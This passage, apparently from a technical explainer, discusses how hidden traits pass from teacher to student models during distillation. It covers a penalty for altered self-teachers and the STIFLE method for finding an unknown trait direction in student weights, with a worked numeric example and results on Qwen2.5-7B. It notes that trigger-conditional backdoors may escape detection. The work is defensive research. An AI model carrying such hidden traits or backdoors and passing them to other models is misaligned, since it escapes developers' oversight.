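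Liminal training would need to be changed to work with altered self-teachers. In the French experiment, the student could learn mathematics without learning to answer in French. An altered copy differs from the original only through the alteration, so on the same text the penalty opposes exactly what the student is meant to learn. In the soup example, "hot" has a probability of 0.70 in the original and 0.24 in the copy, so with equal weights the student would settle at the average, 0.47. Once λ reached zero, the student would again be trained toward 0.24, and toward any side effects as well. Applying the penalty to text that the alteration should not affect, as a retain set does in unlearning, would avoid this conflict.

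### Finding an unknown trait

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for the trait in the student's weights. Their method, STIFLE, assumes that a teacher's trait affects everything it writes in much the same way, while different tasks call for different skills. The developer has the teacher write several data sets, fine-tunes a separate copy of the original model on each, and records the weight changes Δ₁ to Δₘ. With Δ̄ for their average and S for their covariance matrix, the estimated trait direction is

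u ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

If the trait and the skills vary independently, this calculation divides the average change in each by its variance. Suppose four data sets change the weights by 1.1, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.9 along the trait, and by 9, 1, 9 and 1 along a skill. The averages are 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, so the average weight change points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 16, so dividing gives 100 for the trait and 0.31 for the skill.

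Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with animal preferences and ten tasks, including number lists, lists of names, news summaries and code. They estimated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from a student trained on the tenth. In the cases they plotted, removing some amount of it eliminated the preference without lowering task performance. Pushing the weights much too far along the direction made the student mention the animal even when asked for the capital of France, so a developer who does not know the trait could identify it from the answers.

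The method always produces some direction, even if no trait exists, so a person has to interpret the result. It also needs many data sets and a training run for each. In the tests, every data set came from a teacher with the same system prompt. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions might not hold for a trait that appears only under certain conditions, such as a backdoor.

With an altered self-teacher, the intended change would also be consistent across data sets. If a developer distilled a refusal vector with STIFLE's procedure, the estimated direction would probably contain refusal along with its side effects, and removing it would undo the training. The developer could still use the direction for diagnosis, by exaggerating it and checking the answers for changes other than refusal.
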